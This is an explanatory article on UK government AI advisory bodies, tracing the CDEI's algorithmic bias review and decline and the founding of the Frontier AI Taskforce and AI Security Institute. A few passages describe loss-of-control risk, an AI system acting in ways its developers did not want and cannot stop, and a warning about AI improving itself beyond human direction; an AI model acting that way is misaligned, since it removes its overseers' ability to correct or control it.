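# How UK government AI advisory bodies moved from algorithmic bias to frontier safety

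## The bodies, the dates and the two kinds of risk

Since 2018 the UK government has set up a series of bodies to advise it on artificial intelligence. The early ones dealt mainly with data ethics, meaning how councils, police forces, banks and employers should use software to make decisions about people, and how to tell when that software treats some of them unfairly. The later ones deal mainly with the most capable AI models and the damage these could do.

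In November 2020 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then the government's expert body on data and AI, published a review of bias in algorithmic decisions in recruitment, financial services, policing and local government. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question prime ministers, that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and in ways nobody could be sure of controlling (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). By then the CDEI no longer existed, and his advice came from the AI Security Institute (AISI). In the transcript, which the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham reads from AISI's letter and credits an earlier prime minister, Rishi Sunak, with founding the institute. Between the review and the warning, ministers created,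 renamed, moved or closed seven AI bodies.

### Algorithmic bias

Algorithmic bias is a systematic and unjustified difference in how automated or computer-assisted decisions treat groups of people. A routine check can easily miss it, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a benefits office uses a model to flag claims that look fraudulent. The office handles 1,000 claims from each of two groups, A and B, and in each group 100 claims are fraudulent and 900 are honest. The model is 90% accurate for both groups, but it wrongly flags 45 honest people and misses 55 frauds in group A, while it wrongly flags 90 honest people and misses 10 frauds in group B. A wrongful flag may lead to a frozen payment or an investigation, and an honest claimant in group B has a 10% chance of getting one, compared with 5% in group A.

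The gap appears only when the office counts how many honest people in each group were wrongly flagged. Accuracy doesn't reveal it, and neither does the share of flags that were correct, which is half in both groups (45 of 90 in A, 90 of 180 in B). To count wrongful flags by group, the office has to know each claimant's group, which it may never have recorded.

The difference in the example is systematic, because the same model would produce it again in the next 2,000 claims, and unjustified, because the two groups cheat at the same rate. Real cases are seldom this simple. When the true rates of fraud differ between groups, a usable model that makes both kinds of mistake cannot give the groups equal shares of correct flags, equal rates of wrongful flags and equal rates of missed fraud at the same time. This limit is mathematical, so better engineering can reduce the problem but not remove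 it. Someone has to decide which inequality to tolerate, which is a question of law and fairness as much as of software. Such questions were the reason for having a data ethics body.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions about biology and draft a letter, whereas the benefits office's model does one job. A model can stop being a frontier model within months as more capable ones are released. In tests of hacking ability, the AI Security Institute found that two recent models that anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

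Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large harm, such as from mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. The fear about weapons and cyberattacks is mostly of misuse, where a person with a capable model might do what used to take a skilled team. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* quotes a similar concern from the government's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, that progress in writing software could increase cybersecurity threats and progress in modelling biology could increase biosecurity threats. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers did not want and cannot stop, which could happen even if nobody intends harm.

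Bias and catastrophic risk require different kinds of evidence and action by different organisations. To find bias, investigators need records of decisions about real people, and any harm has already happened. To estimate catastrophic risk, testers give a model trial tasks, such as breaking into a mock computer network, and infer from the results what might happen outside the laboratory. Any council or employer that buys a scoring tool may have a bias problem, as may the government itself, but only a handful of companies build frontier models.

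A former member of the CDEI's advisory board drew much the same contrast when speaking anonymously to The Record in 2023. In this person's view, the new taskforce concentrated on generative AI and on longer-term national security issues that it had yet to define, while the CDEI concentrated on tools already in daily use. The two sets of questions can apply to the same system, for example when a benefits office builds its fraud checks on a frontier model.

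### Forms of public body, and who can close them

Advisory bodies in British government range from committees that meet a few times a year to organisations with their own Act of Parliament. A body's form largely determines who can end it. The *Public Bodies Handbook*, the Cabinet Office's 2016 guidance for departments, bases the choice of form on how much independence from ministers a body needs to do its job.

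An expert committee consists of outside specialists who advise a department. The department pays for it and lends it civil servants as staff. Its advice is supposed to be independent, but it depends on the government to exist, because a minister or an official appoints the members and can let their terms run out. In September 2025, for example, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) set up an expert group on its planned National Data Library and invited members to serve for 12 months. The group's page, *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026), records that it concluded in September 2026.

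An "office or taskforce", as the Cabinet Office calls it, is a unit of civil servants working on a particular project inside a department. A minister can create one without legislation, and it has no legal existence apart from its department. This makes it quick to set up, close, merge or rename, and a prime minister who reorganises Whitehall can move it elsewhere in a day. The handbook says most such units are expected to last less than three years.

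Arm's-length bodies stand further from ministers. Current government guidance, *Public bodies*, divides them into three types:

- executive agencies, which have their own management but remain legally part of a department (the Met Office is one);
- non-departmental public bodies, which work outside any department within a framework that ministers set (the British Council);
- non-ministerial departments, which have civil servants but no minister of their own (the Food Standards Agency).

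A department that wants to close an arm's-length body must first consult the Cabinet Office's public bodies team. A body created by an administrative decision can be closed by another, but ministers need Parliament's authority to close one created by an Act of Parliament.

Statutory regulators are the hardest to close. The guidance does not put them in a separate class: the Health and Safety Executive is a non-departmental public body, and the energy regulator Ofgem is a non-ministerial department. Their statutory footing protects them, because an Act of Parliament sets their existence and powers. A minister cannot abolish one unless Parliament changes the law or gives ministers the power to do so. Section 1 of the *Public Bodies Act 2011* gives ministers that power over any body on a list in the Act. None of the AI bodies existed when Parliament drew up that list.

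None of these bodies has ever had a statutory footing. Each has been an expert committee, a unit inside a department, or a mixture of the two. The CDEI came closest to a firmer footing, but in September 2021 the responsible minister, John Whittingdale, judged its status as an expert committee adequate, according to UK Parliament's *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021).

The Institute for Government's *How to abolish a public body* (2023) points out that a body's functions often continue after it closes, because the public expects them or a statute requires them. No statute required the CDEI's work, but other teams continued a good deal of it under other names. An account of these bodies therefore needs to trace separately what happened to the subjects they worked on.

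### The seven bodies

Three departments recur in the table. DCMS, the culture department, held digital policy until February 2023, when Sunak created DSIT, which became the parent of nearly every AI body. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reported that Burnham abolished DSIT in his first days in office in July 2026. The Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of government, took over AISI, AI strategy and the adoption of AI in the public sector from DSIT. The government's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* assigns the Government Digital Service (GDS), the central team for online public services, to DCMS.

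| Body | Dates | Parent department | Form | Task | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office for AI | 2018 to about 2024 | DCMS and the business department jointly; DSIT from 2023 | Unit inside a department | Develop and coordinate AI policy | Gone; DSIT absorbed it into its own policy teams |
| CDEI, later the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA Unit) | 2018 to January 2025; new name from February 2024 | DCMS; DSIT from 2023 | Expert committee with a staff unit; staff unit alone from September 2023 | Advise on trustworthy use of data and AI, and help organisations put it into practice | Gone; DSIT divided its teams between GDS and two other units |
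| AI Council | 2019 to 2023 | DCMS and the business department jointly; DSIT from 2023 | Expert committee | Bring advice from industry and universities on AI strategy | Gone |
| Foundation Model Taskforce, later Frontier AI Taskforce | April to November 2023 | DSIT | Unit inside a department | Assess the risks of frontier models | Became AISI |
| AI Safety Institute, later AI Security Institute (AISI) | From November 2023; new name from February 2025 | DSIT; Cabinet Office from July 2026 | Unit inside a department | Test frontier models, research safeguards, inform governments | Active |
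| GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel | First meeting March 2026 | DSIT, through GDS | Expert committee in all but name | Advise on and challenge the government's own use of AI | Its host, GDS, now belongs to DCMS |
| Prime Minister's AI Taskforce | From July 2026 | Cabinet Office | Unit inside a department | Direct AI strategy and spread the use of AI in public services | Active |

"CDEI" referred to both a board of outside experts and a staff of civil servants, which ended at different times. The board closed on 9 September 2023, according to a notice on its terms of reference, *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021). A month later, the technology minister Viscount Camrose told the House of Lords that the members' fixed terms had run out, as reported in Church in Parliament's *Bishop of Oxford asks about Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2023). The staff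 stayed on and became the Responsible Technology Adoption (RTA) Unit. According to the unit's farewell post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), the team working on the public sector's use of AI went to GDS, the team working with business on checking AI systems went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the team researching public attitudes joined a digital inclusion team.

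The two taskforces are easy to confuse. The Taskforce of 2023 had £100 million and was chaired by the investor Ian Hogarth, who had publicly called for a slower race towards what he termed "God-like AI". The Prime Minister's AI Taskforce of 2026 has a broader and more commercial purpose. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) gives its remit as transforming public services and unlocking growth, and names Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, as chair. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that the civil servant Ollie Ilott had been appointed to run it. AISI sits in the same part of the Cabinet Office but remains a separate body. In September 2026 Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, moved to a lighter role with a post in each, as vice-chair of the institute and security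 adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Both strands of work still have a body of some kind, but they differ greatly in size. AISI employs more than 100 technical staff. The panel on responsible AI has an independent chair and 14 outside members. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* describes the members' job as advising ministers and officials and scrutinising the government's approach. GDS also has its own staff working on responsible use, but the panel is the nearest thing to a successor to the CDEI's board. It first met more than two years after the board closed.

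### Four explanations of the shift

There are four competing explanations for the shift to frontier safety in 2023. The first is that general-purpose models improved so quickly around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 that a responsible government had to turn its attention to what they might do next. The second is that a small network of researchers, funders and entrepreneurs who already feared catastrophe from AI gained influence with ministers and officials and set the agenda. The third is that frontier safety suited ministers politically, because they could host a summit and claim world leadership without binding British industry or examining their own departments' algorithms. The fourth, offered by some former insiders, is that the older bodies were already weak, so the new ones had little to displace.

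These explanations can all be true, but they do not all explain the same events. Weakness might explain the end of the CDEI and the Office for AI, but not the choice to spend £100 million on frontier models. The release of ChatGPT might explain that spending, but it cannot explain why Whittingdale turned down a statutory footing for the CDEI 14 months earlier.

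## The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, its bias review and its decline

### A wide remit and no powers

The idea of a national body for data ethics came from outside government. The Royal Statistical Society had campaigned for a data ethics council since 2016, according to its *RSS responds to consultation regarding new data ethics centre*. A working group of the Royal Society and the British Academy had called for closer stewardship of data. When the government announced the CDEI in the November 2017 Budget, the Nuffield Foundation partly credited that working group in its *Response to the 2017 budget announcement* (2017).

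Ministers consulted on the CDEI's design in 2018 and received more than 100 responses. Some businesses thought the plans focused too much on ethics and too little on innovation. Charities and academics worried that a body with close links to industry would struggle to challenge unethical practice. In its response that November, the government said that ethics and innovation supported each other and told the CDEI to pursue both.

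The terms of reference required the CDEI to look for risks, opportunities and gaps in regulation, set out good practice, and advise the government on changes to law and policy. It had to consider the economic effects of its advice, including on the UK's appeal to investors. Its working themes were online targeting, fairness, transparency, legal liability, access to data and intellectual property. None dealt specifically with the dangers of very capable AI. Its first chair, Roger Taylor, who had co-founded the health data company Dr Foster, told MPs in February 2019 that the CDEI would concentrate on the short to medium term, where he saw a real risk of harm or of missed opportunities (Science and Technology Committee, *Work of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*, 2019).

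At the same hearing, the Labour MP Darren Jones asked which powers would help the CDEI if the Department for Work and Pensions refused to cooperate with an inquiry. "None," Taylor replied, except the power to report the refusal publicly. The CDEI could not demand documents from a company or a police force either. Jones described a police ethics review in which the software supplier had blacked out so much, on grounds of commercial secrecy, that the reviewers could not reach any conclusions. Taylor proposed working with regulators that did have such powers, including the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law.

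The government promised to answer the CDEI's substantive recommendations within six months, and the Secretary of State was to lay the centre's annual report before Parliament. But the chair had to agree each year's work with the Secretary of State, whose department supplied the CDEI's staff and money.

Ministers presented this as a temporary arrangement. They called a statutory footing "the most effective way to secure its long-term credibility, accountability and effectiveness". The digital minister Margot James told the Commons that the CDEI would become "totally independent of the Government in due course", according to *Parliamentary Debate*, Streetguide's copy of the official record. Taylor thought an Act was the right way to secure an independent adviser, but told MPs that in practice it wouldn't make "the blindest bit of difference", because his board would behave independently anyway.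 He wanted to test the model before asking for powers, and hoped to return to the question of legislation early in 2020.

His first board could plausibly have done what he said. It included Luciano Floridi and Adrian Weller from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI; Edwina Dunn from the data industry; the experienced regulators Glenys Stacey and Patricia Hodgson; the fertility doctor Robert Winston; and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford. But the members' independence depended on how they behaved and on whether ministers were willing to reappoint people like them.

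The CDEI's initial budget was £9 million over three years. Taylor said this would not pay for a campaign to raise public awareness, and that the CDEI would need more money to do everything the public might reasonably expect of it. The table combines figures from the CDEI's two-year review of July 2021 with two answers the minister Ian Murray gave in October 2025, both of which Parallel Parliament published as *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2025).

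| Year | Staff | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 3 people | |
| 2019/20 | | £2.5 million |
| 2021/22 | 46 people (2021) | £4.5 million |
| End of 2022/23 | 29.9 full-time equivalents | |
| End of 2023/24, as the RTA Unit | About 32.9 full-time equivalents | |

The figure of 46 is a headcount, while the later figures are full-time equivalents, so they are not strictly comparable. Part-time work is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because if nobody had left between 2021 and March 2023, the average employee would have had to work less than two-thirds of a full week.

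The AI Sector Deal, a 2018 agreement between government and industry backed by £1 billion of investment, provided for two other bodies alongside the CDEI. The Office for AI was responsible for carrying out the deal and encouraging responsible use of AI across the economy. It also acted as secretariat to the AI Council, which was supposed to provide leadership and keep up momentum. Like the CDEI, neither body could give orders to councils, police forces or companies. Respondents to the consultation had already warned about duplication, and the government told the CDEI to explain in its strategy how it would work with the other two.

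### What the bias review found

The Chancellor announced the review of algorithmic bias in the October 2018 Budget. The pandemic delayed it, and the CDEI published its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making* on 27 November 2020. The CDEI chose recruitment, financial services, policing and local government because organisations in all four made many decisions with serious consequences for individuals, were increasingly interested in algorithms, and had a history of biased human decision-making. It did not claim that these were the worst cases.

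Much of the evidence came from other people's research. Michael Rovatsos of the University of Edinburgh led a summary of the literature, and the AI company Faculty studied technical methods for reducing bias. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, sent freedom of information requests to every police force in England and Wales and interviewed more than 60 people. The CDEI put out an open call for evidence, interviewed recruitment and finance companies, and commissioned opinion polls. It also ran an online experiment on bank lending with the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that studies how people make decisions.

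These methods could show which tools organisations used, how they checked them and what worried them, but not whether a particular tool treated one group worse than another. Finding that out requires records of the tool's decisions, broken down by group. The CDEI had no power to demand such records, and many organisations did not have them.

Recruiters were the best equipped to check for bias. Most of those the CDEI interviewed already collected data on applicants' sex, ethnicity and other characteristics, and kept it apart from the hiring decision. They had good reason to collect it, because British research had found that candidates from ethnic minorities had to send up to 60% more applications than white candidates to get a positive reply. Software could reduce this prejudice, but it could also learn it. One company trained a model on its own employees' records and found that it treated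 the name "Jared" as a strong sign of a good applicant. British firms had no official guidance on how the Equality Act 2010, the main law against discrimination, applied to such tools, so many software suppliers used an American rule of thumb, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, if 50% of men get through a sift, at least 40% of women should too. The CDEI pointed out that the rule is not part of British law and that meeting it proves little about whether a tool is lawful in Britain.

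Banks had used statistics to score borrowers for decades, and most still relied on fairly simple models whose results they could explain to customers. But they generally avoided collecting data on ethnicity and similar characteristics, partly for fear of appearing to use it, so they could not properly test their decisions for bias. Leaving such data out of a model does not make the model fair, because other information can stand in for it, as a postcode partly does for race. The CDEI concluded that the extent of bias in British finance was still unclear. In its experiment, participants moved on average twice as much money away from a bank when they learned that its algorithm used social media data or information that could stand in for sex or ethnicity.

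The CDEI found that police forces had few tools in operation and no official national guidance on using them. Twelve of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using or developing software to predict where crime would happen. The danger lay largely in the data, since Home Office figures showed that officers stopped and searched Black people at 9.7 times the rate for white people. If a model is trained on such records, police may use its predictions to send more officers to the same places, where they make more arrests and so produce more records of the same kind. The CDEI said there was no current evidence that police algorithms in the UK were racially biased, but this is weak reassurance because it also called for more research into bias in police data.

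Nobody knew how many councils used algorithms. A Guardian investigation found that at least 140 of 408 councils had contracts for software to look for benefit fraud, identify children at risk or allocate school places. Researchers at Cardiff University sent freedom of information requests, but a fifth were delayed or went unanswered. Councils had lost £16 billion of funding over a decade and hoped that prediction would save money, but many had data too poor to support it. Some held off buying the software because they could not afford to help the families it would identify.

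### The recommendations

Of the review's 17 recommendations, ten were for government and seven for regulators. Most concerned guidance or coordination. The review recommended that the government explain how the Equality Act applied to algorithms and how organisations could lawfully collect the data needed to test them, since many organisations wrongly believed that data protection law forbade it. It also recommended that the Home Office decide who was in charge of data analytics in policing, that councils get national guidance, and that the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces the Equality Act, make sure it had the capacity to investigate discrimination by algorithms.

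The most demanding recommendation was a mandatory duty of transparency for every public body that used an algorithm with a significant influence on significant decisions about individuals. Each body would have to proactively publish how it had decided to use the algorithm, the type of algorithm, its role in the wider decision and the steps taken to treat people fairly. The CDEI singled out public bodies because people can usually stop using a company they distrust, but can seldom avoid dealing with the state.

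This duty addressed a difficulty that the CDEI had met in local government. Outsiders cannot ask whether an algorithm is fair if they don't know it exists. Publication alone would not have revealed the gap in the benefits example, but it would have told claimants, journalists and lawyers that the model existed. The duty eventually led to the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template that the government published in November 2021.

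The CDEI thought existing law could do much to address algorithmic bias if people understood it, and did not ask for a new regulator or Act of Parliament on the subject. A recent judgment supported this view. In 2020 the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police over live facial recognition, partly because the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex, even though nobody had shown that it was. The CDEI took this to suggest that public bodies already had a general duty to check for bias, and said that legislation might follow if existing law proved inadequate.

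### The exam results of August 2020

Before the review came out, an algorithm used to grade exams had made algorithmic bias front-page news. The government had cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, had teachers predict a grade for each A-level student and rank the students in each subject. It then applied a statistical model to stop grades rising sharply. For a large class, the model started from the grades that the school's students had earned in the subject in earlier years, adjusted them for the current students' previous exam results, and assigned the resulting grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. It did not use the predicted grades for these classes. For very small classes the statistics were unreliable, so Ofqual used the teachers' predictions.

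When the results came out on 13 August, nearly 40% of A-level grades in England were lower than teachers had predicted. A strong student could be denied a top grade because few earlier students at the same school had earned one. Private schools benefited more often from the exception because they teach more subjects in very small classes. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and on 17 August the government abandoned the model and used the teachers' predictions wherever they were higher.

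The affair should have been an opportunity for the CDEI to show its expertise, but its chair, Taylor, also chaired Ofqual. He had told MPs in 2019 that he could do both jobs, and Ofqual's chief regulator had agreed. Now he had to withdraw from any changes to the final version of the bias review. The CDEI said almost nothing about the best-known algorithm in the country. It stated in a footnote that it had played no direct part in assessing Ofqual's approach and had not been able to treat the exam results in full depth.

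The affair shifted public opinion slightly but did not turn people against algorithms in general. In polling before the results, 57% of people knew that organisations used algorithms to help make decisions about them, and by October 62% did. Among those who knew, the share who objected in principle to even a "fair and accurate" algorithm rose from 19% to 23%. The affair did give campaigners and politicians a widely recognised example.

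### An adviser's objection

On the day the review was published, one of its three independent advisers criticised it for not going far enough. The adviser, who led the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body on technology and employment, supported the findings but argued in the institute's *Reviewing bias is welcome* (2020) that "bias" is a contested word that people associate mainly with individual prejudice. The adviser thought the larger problem was that algorithms learn from an unequal society and then project its inequalities into the future. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Accountability for algorithms* (2020) makes a slightly different criticism, directly blaming the review's limits on its terms of reference.

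The adviser wanted an Accountability for Algorithms Act, which would require organisations to assess in advance how their systems would affect equality and to correct any harm they found. The adviser wrote that voluntary guidance had failed and that more guidance would fail too. The adviser also regretted that the transparency duty covered only the public sector, even though private employers were buying the same kinds of tools.

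The complaint about prejudice is not entirely fair to the review, which discussed historical inequality at length and defined bias as an unfair skew in results, regardless of intent. The complaint about scope is stronger, because the CDEI had set aside other kinds of unfairness, such as arbitrary decisions and the failure to consider a person's own circumstances. These had angered the A-level students, many of whom objected to being graded on their school's past results and would have objected whichever groups gained or lost. A review of unfair algorithmic decisions, rather than biased ones, would have had to address those objections.

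It is harder to say whether the word also prevented a new law. The adviser's institute had proposed its Act only a month earlier and wanted the CDEI to back it. The CDEI's existing functions included advising on changes to the law, so it could have recommended legislation on bias, but it chose to try guidance first.

### From advising ministers to carrying out their policy

At the start of 2021 the CDEI still looked like a growing organisation. Civil Service World's *DCMS upgrades Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation role* (2021) reports that in February DCMS raised the grade of the executive director's job to reflect what it called the centre's expanding role, with a staff of up to 50. The CDEI could also claim some influence. Its review of online targeting, published in February 2020, recommended that a regulator oversee how social media platforms choose what to show people, and the CDEI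 said the government adopted the spirit of this in its draft Online Safety Bill. The centre had also advised on the NHS contact-tracing app, which more than 20 million people downloaded.

That practical work appealed to Taylor. In July 2021, as he and the first board finished their terms, he wrote that the debate had moved from principles to making them work in real organisations. The CDEI would concentrate on three subjects: sharing data, helping public bodies to innovate, and AI assurance, which means independent checks that show a buyer or regulator whether an AI system can be trusted. Bias came up within these subjects but was no longer a separate one.

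Two months later Whittingdale went further. In the statement that ruled out a statutory footing, he gave the CDEI "the primary role of operationalising government's data and AI policy", according to UK Parliament, and told it to concentrate on current government priorities. He also decided it would not report to Parliament separately from DCMS. Taylor had wanted the CDEI to help organisations apply ethical principles, whereas Whittingdale wanted it to help with the government's own programme. A body with that job is badly placed to say the programme is wrong. In 2019 Taylor had told MPs that an independent adviser's purpose included telling ministers what they should not have done.

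The emphasis in the CDEI's language also moved towards what the businesses in the consultation had wanted. On the day of Whittingdale's statement, the CDEI's *Continuing to improve equity diversity inclusion* (2021) described the centre's future work as "enabling trustworthy innovation in the real-world". The phrase keeps an ethical element, because people must be able to trust the product, but it assumes that the innovation will go ahead. The 2018 terms of reference had also called for innovation, alongside advice that was "independent, impartial, proportionate and evidence-based".

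The new board was still a serious one. It had thirteen members in January 2022, according to the CDEI's minutes, including the AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the frontier developer Anthropic. But it had no permanent chair, and Dunn, the former deputy chair, agreed to lead it while DCMS looked for one. She left in January 2023 with a farewell post, *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* (2023), and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, replaced her as interim chair. By September 2023 the board had shrunk to eight members.

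### The closure of the board

In 2023 the government ended both of its outside advisory committees on AI, the AI Council and the CDEI's board. Officials told the board's members in August that it would close. On 9 September, without a public farewell, the government marked the board's web page as closed in a way that sent no email alert to subscribers, The Record reported. On 26 September, after the press had noticed, the CDEI thanked the members in a post, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), which said that their terms "have now ended". In the same post one of the members, the law professor Marion Oswald, called the closure "the disbanding of the Advisory Board".

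Both descriptions are accurate. Ministers had appointed the members in September 2021, two years earlier. But a minister does not have to close a board when its members' terms end, and Whittingdale had kept several members of the first board when he appointed the second. A former member told Computer Weekly that there was "certainly an option for the board to continue" (*UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*, 2023). Lawrence told The Record that nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand.

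The government wanted flexibility, and DSIT said it would draw on a wider pool of experts as projects required. This would give it specialist advice, but it removed a check. Board members had come through the public appointments process, met as a group and kept minutes, so they could raise subjects that officials had not asked about. An expert consulted on a single project has much less opportunity to do that. Church in Parliament reported that Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, asked in the House of Lords what had happened. He had sat on the centre's first board.

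The staff carried on, and in February 2024 the government renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. In another answer published by Parallel Parliament, Murray later told Parliament that the new name had not changed the remit. That is probably right, because the important change had come in 2021. The new name reflected that change by dropping "data ethics" and adding "adoption". Eleven months after the renaming, DSIT dispersed the unit's teams.

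### Were the older bodies already failing?

The main evidence that these bodies were failing before frontier AI became a priority is the order of events. Ministers dropped the statutory footing in September 2021, and with it the plan for separate reports to Parliament. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the Taskforce began in April 2023. By then the CDEI had gone 20 months without a permanent chair and had probably lost a substantial part of its staff. The staffing figures do not show exactly when people left, so some may have gone in the months after ChatGPT appeared, but all these departures came before the Taskforce existed.

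A former senior CDEI official told The Record that by the time the CDEI was under its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, the government no longer had a clear idea of what it was for. "They weren't invested in what we were doing," the official said. The official said the Office for AI had similar trouble, as it could not interest ministers in its work and its white papers were repeatedly delayed. A former board member complained that central government had made little use of the ATRS and that the March 2023 AI white paper did not promote it. Both spoke anonymously, and people who have lost a role may judge harshly those who ended it, but the written record supports their main points.

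On this account, the CDEI had lost much of its independence while frontier safety was still a minor interest in Whitehall, so frontier safety did not displace a thriving data ethics programme. The board was easy to close because it had no legal protection, an interim chair and a shrinking membership. The account explains the loss of independence and the board's closure well, but it fits the staffing figures less well, since staff numbers rose slightly, from 29.9 to about 32.9 full-time equivalents, in the year the Taskforce was set up.

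The CDEI's weakness also only partly explains its end, because ministers were largely responsible for that weakness. They set the budget, left the chair unfilled and withdrew the promised law. The CDEI's early record shows that an advisory committee without powers could still influence policy when ministers wanted its advice, as they did on online targeting. If the CDEI ended because it was weak, it ended partly because successive governments cared less about its subject, and its weakness does not explain why they did.

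The CDEI's lack of power to compel anybody also does not explain why the government set up the Taskforce, which had no such power either. The Taskforce's £100 million was more than 20 times the CDEI's annual budget in 2021/22. If ministers thought the existing bodies were too weak to deal with systems like ChatGPT, they could have spent some of that money on strengthening them, or widened the CDEI's remit to cover frontier models. Instead, they created a new body with a different subject. In early September 2023, the government announced a formal advisory board for the Taskforce, and days later it closed the CDEI's board in favour of a more flexible pool of experts.

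## How the frontier AI institute was set up in 2023

### The white paper and the first £100 million

In the spring of 2023, while the CDEI still had its board, catastrophic risk was a small part of the government's AI policy. On 29 March the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, published the UK government's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). It proposed no new law at first. Existing regulators would apply five principles to AI, including fairness, and the government warned that unaddressed concerns about bias and discrimination would undermine public trust. In a box about a planned central team for monitoring AI risks, the government said the team would watch for "high impact but low probability" risks, such as AI-related threats to biosecurity and existential risk from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual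 tasks.

A separate section covered foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The government admitted that researchers did not agree on how these models worked, what they could do or what risks they posed. It still proposed no special duties for the few companies that built them, because it thought making these companies too responsible for how others used their models would hamper innovation.

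Ministers had promised a Foundation Model Taskforce in an update to their foreign and defence strategy, and on 24 April Sunak and Donelan gave it £100 million in start-up money. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*, the Taskforce would invest in infrastructure for foundation models and in procurement for public services, with the first trials within six months. Ministers wanted the UK to have its own capabilities and to adopt the technology widely. They also wanted to set a global standard for safety, but mainly so that businesses and the public would trust the models enough to use them. The announcement does not mention mass-casualty weapons or loss of control. Ministers therefore funded the Taskforce before they publicly linked it to catastrophic risk, so any explanation of the shift has to account for this change of purpose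 as well as the size of the sum.

### Chief executives, extinction and a new chair

The change took less than eight weeks. On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading developers of frontier models. In their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they described risks ranging from "disinformation and national security, to existential threats". In March the government had left existential risk to a monitoring team it had not yet set up, but by May the Prime Minister was discussing it with the heads of companies that might cause it. The government had not dropped its original plan, and the chief executives also agreed to work with the Taskforce on using AI to improve public services.

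On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the three chief executives who had met Sunak and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. They did not estimate the risk or propose a policy for reducing it, but anyone in government who wanted to talk about extinction could now cite AI developers.

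Hogarth became the Taskforce's chair on 18 June. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, safety research would be a key focus in the coming months, in preparation for a global summit the UK would host later that year. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or tools for making them safe. By then, AI companies had promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety.

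On 7 September the Taskforce replaced "Foundation Model" in its name with "Frontier AI". In a statement to Parliament on 19 September, published by Parallel Parliament, ministers said they had chosen the new name to acknowledge the Taskforce's role in evaluating frontier risks. In it, they still described the £100 million as money to help the UK adopt safe AI.

### How the Taskforce differed from the CDEI

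The CDEI's chair had to agree each year's work with a single secretary of state, whereas Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the technology secretary. The Taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, had come directly from running the domestic side of Sunak's private office. Hogarth called the Taskforce a "start-up inside government", but the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) acknowledged in its first progress report that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". DSIT's most senior civil servant was accountable for its spending, the Treasury had its usual controls, and ministers answered for it in Parliament. Unlike the CDEI, the Taskforce had the Prime Minister's attention, but no law guaranteed that this would last.

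Hogarth's advisory board was also very different. Its first seven members were:

- Bengio and another AI researcher, Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI
- three senior national security officials, including the director of the intelligence agency GCHQ
- a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges
- Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who was one of the Prime Minister's representatives for the summit.

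The CDEI's first board had included a bishop, a data ethicist and two experienced regulators, but nobody on Hogarth's list came from data ethics, equality law or consumer protection.

The Taskforce set out to hire people who could test models themselves. When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The table draws on his first two progress reports, his *AI Safety Institute* (2024), the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) and government funding announcements. The last row comes from the AI Security Institute's website.

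| Date | Technical researchers | Combined experience | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | | | £100 million in start-up funding |
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 years | |
| September 2023 | | Over 50 years | |
| October 2023 | | 150 years | |
| November 2023 | | | Promise of the 2024/25 budget every year for the rest of the decade |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 years | |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | | Up to £8.5 million for outside research |
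| 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | | £66 million a year |

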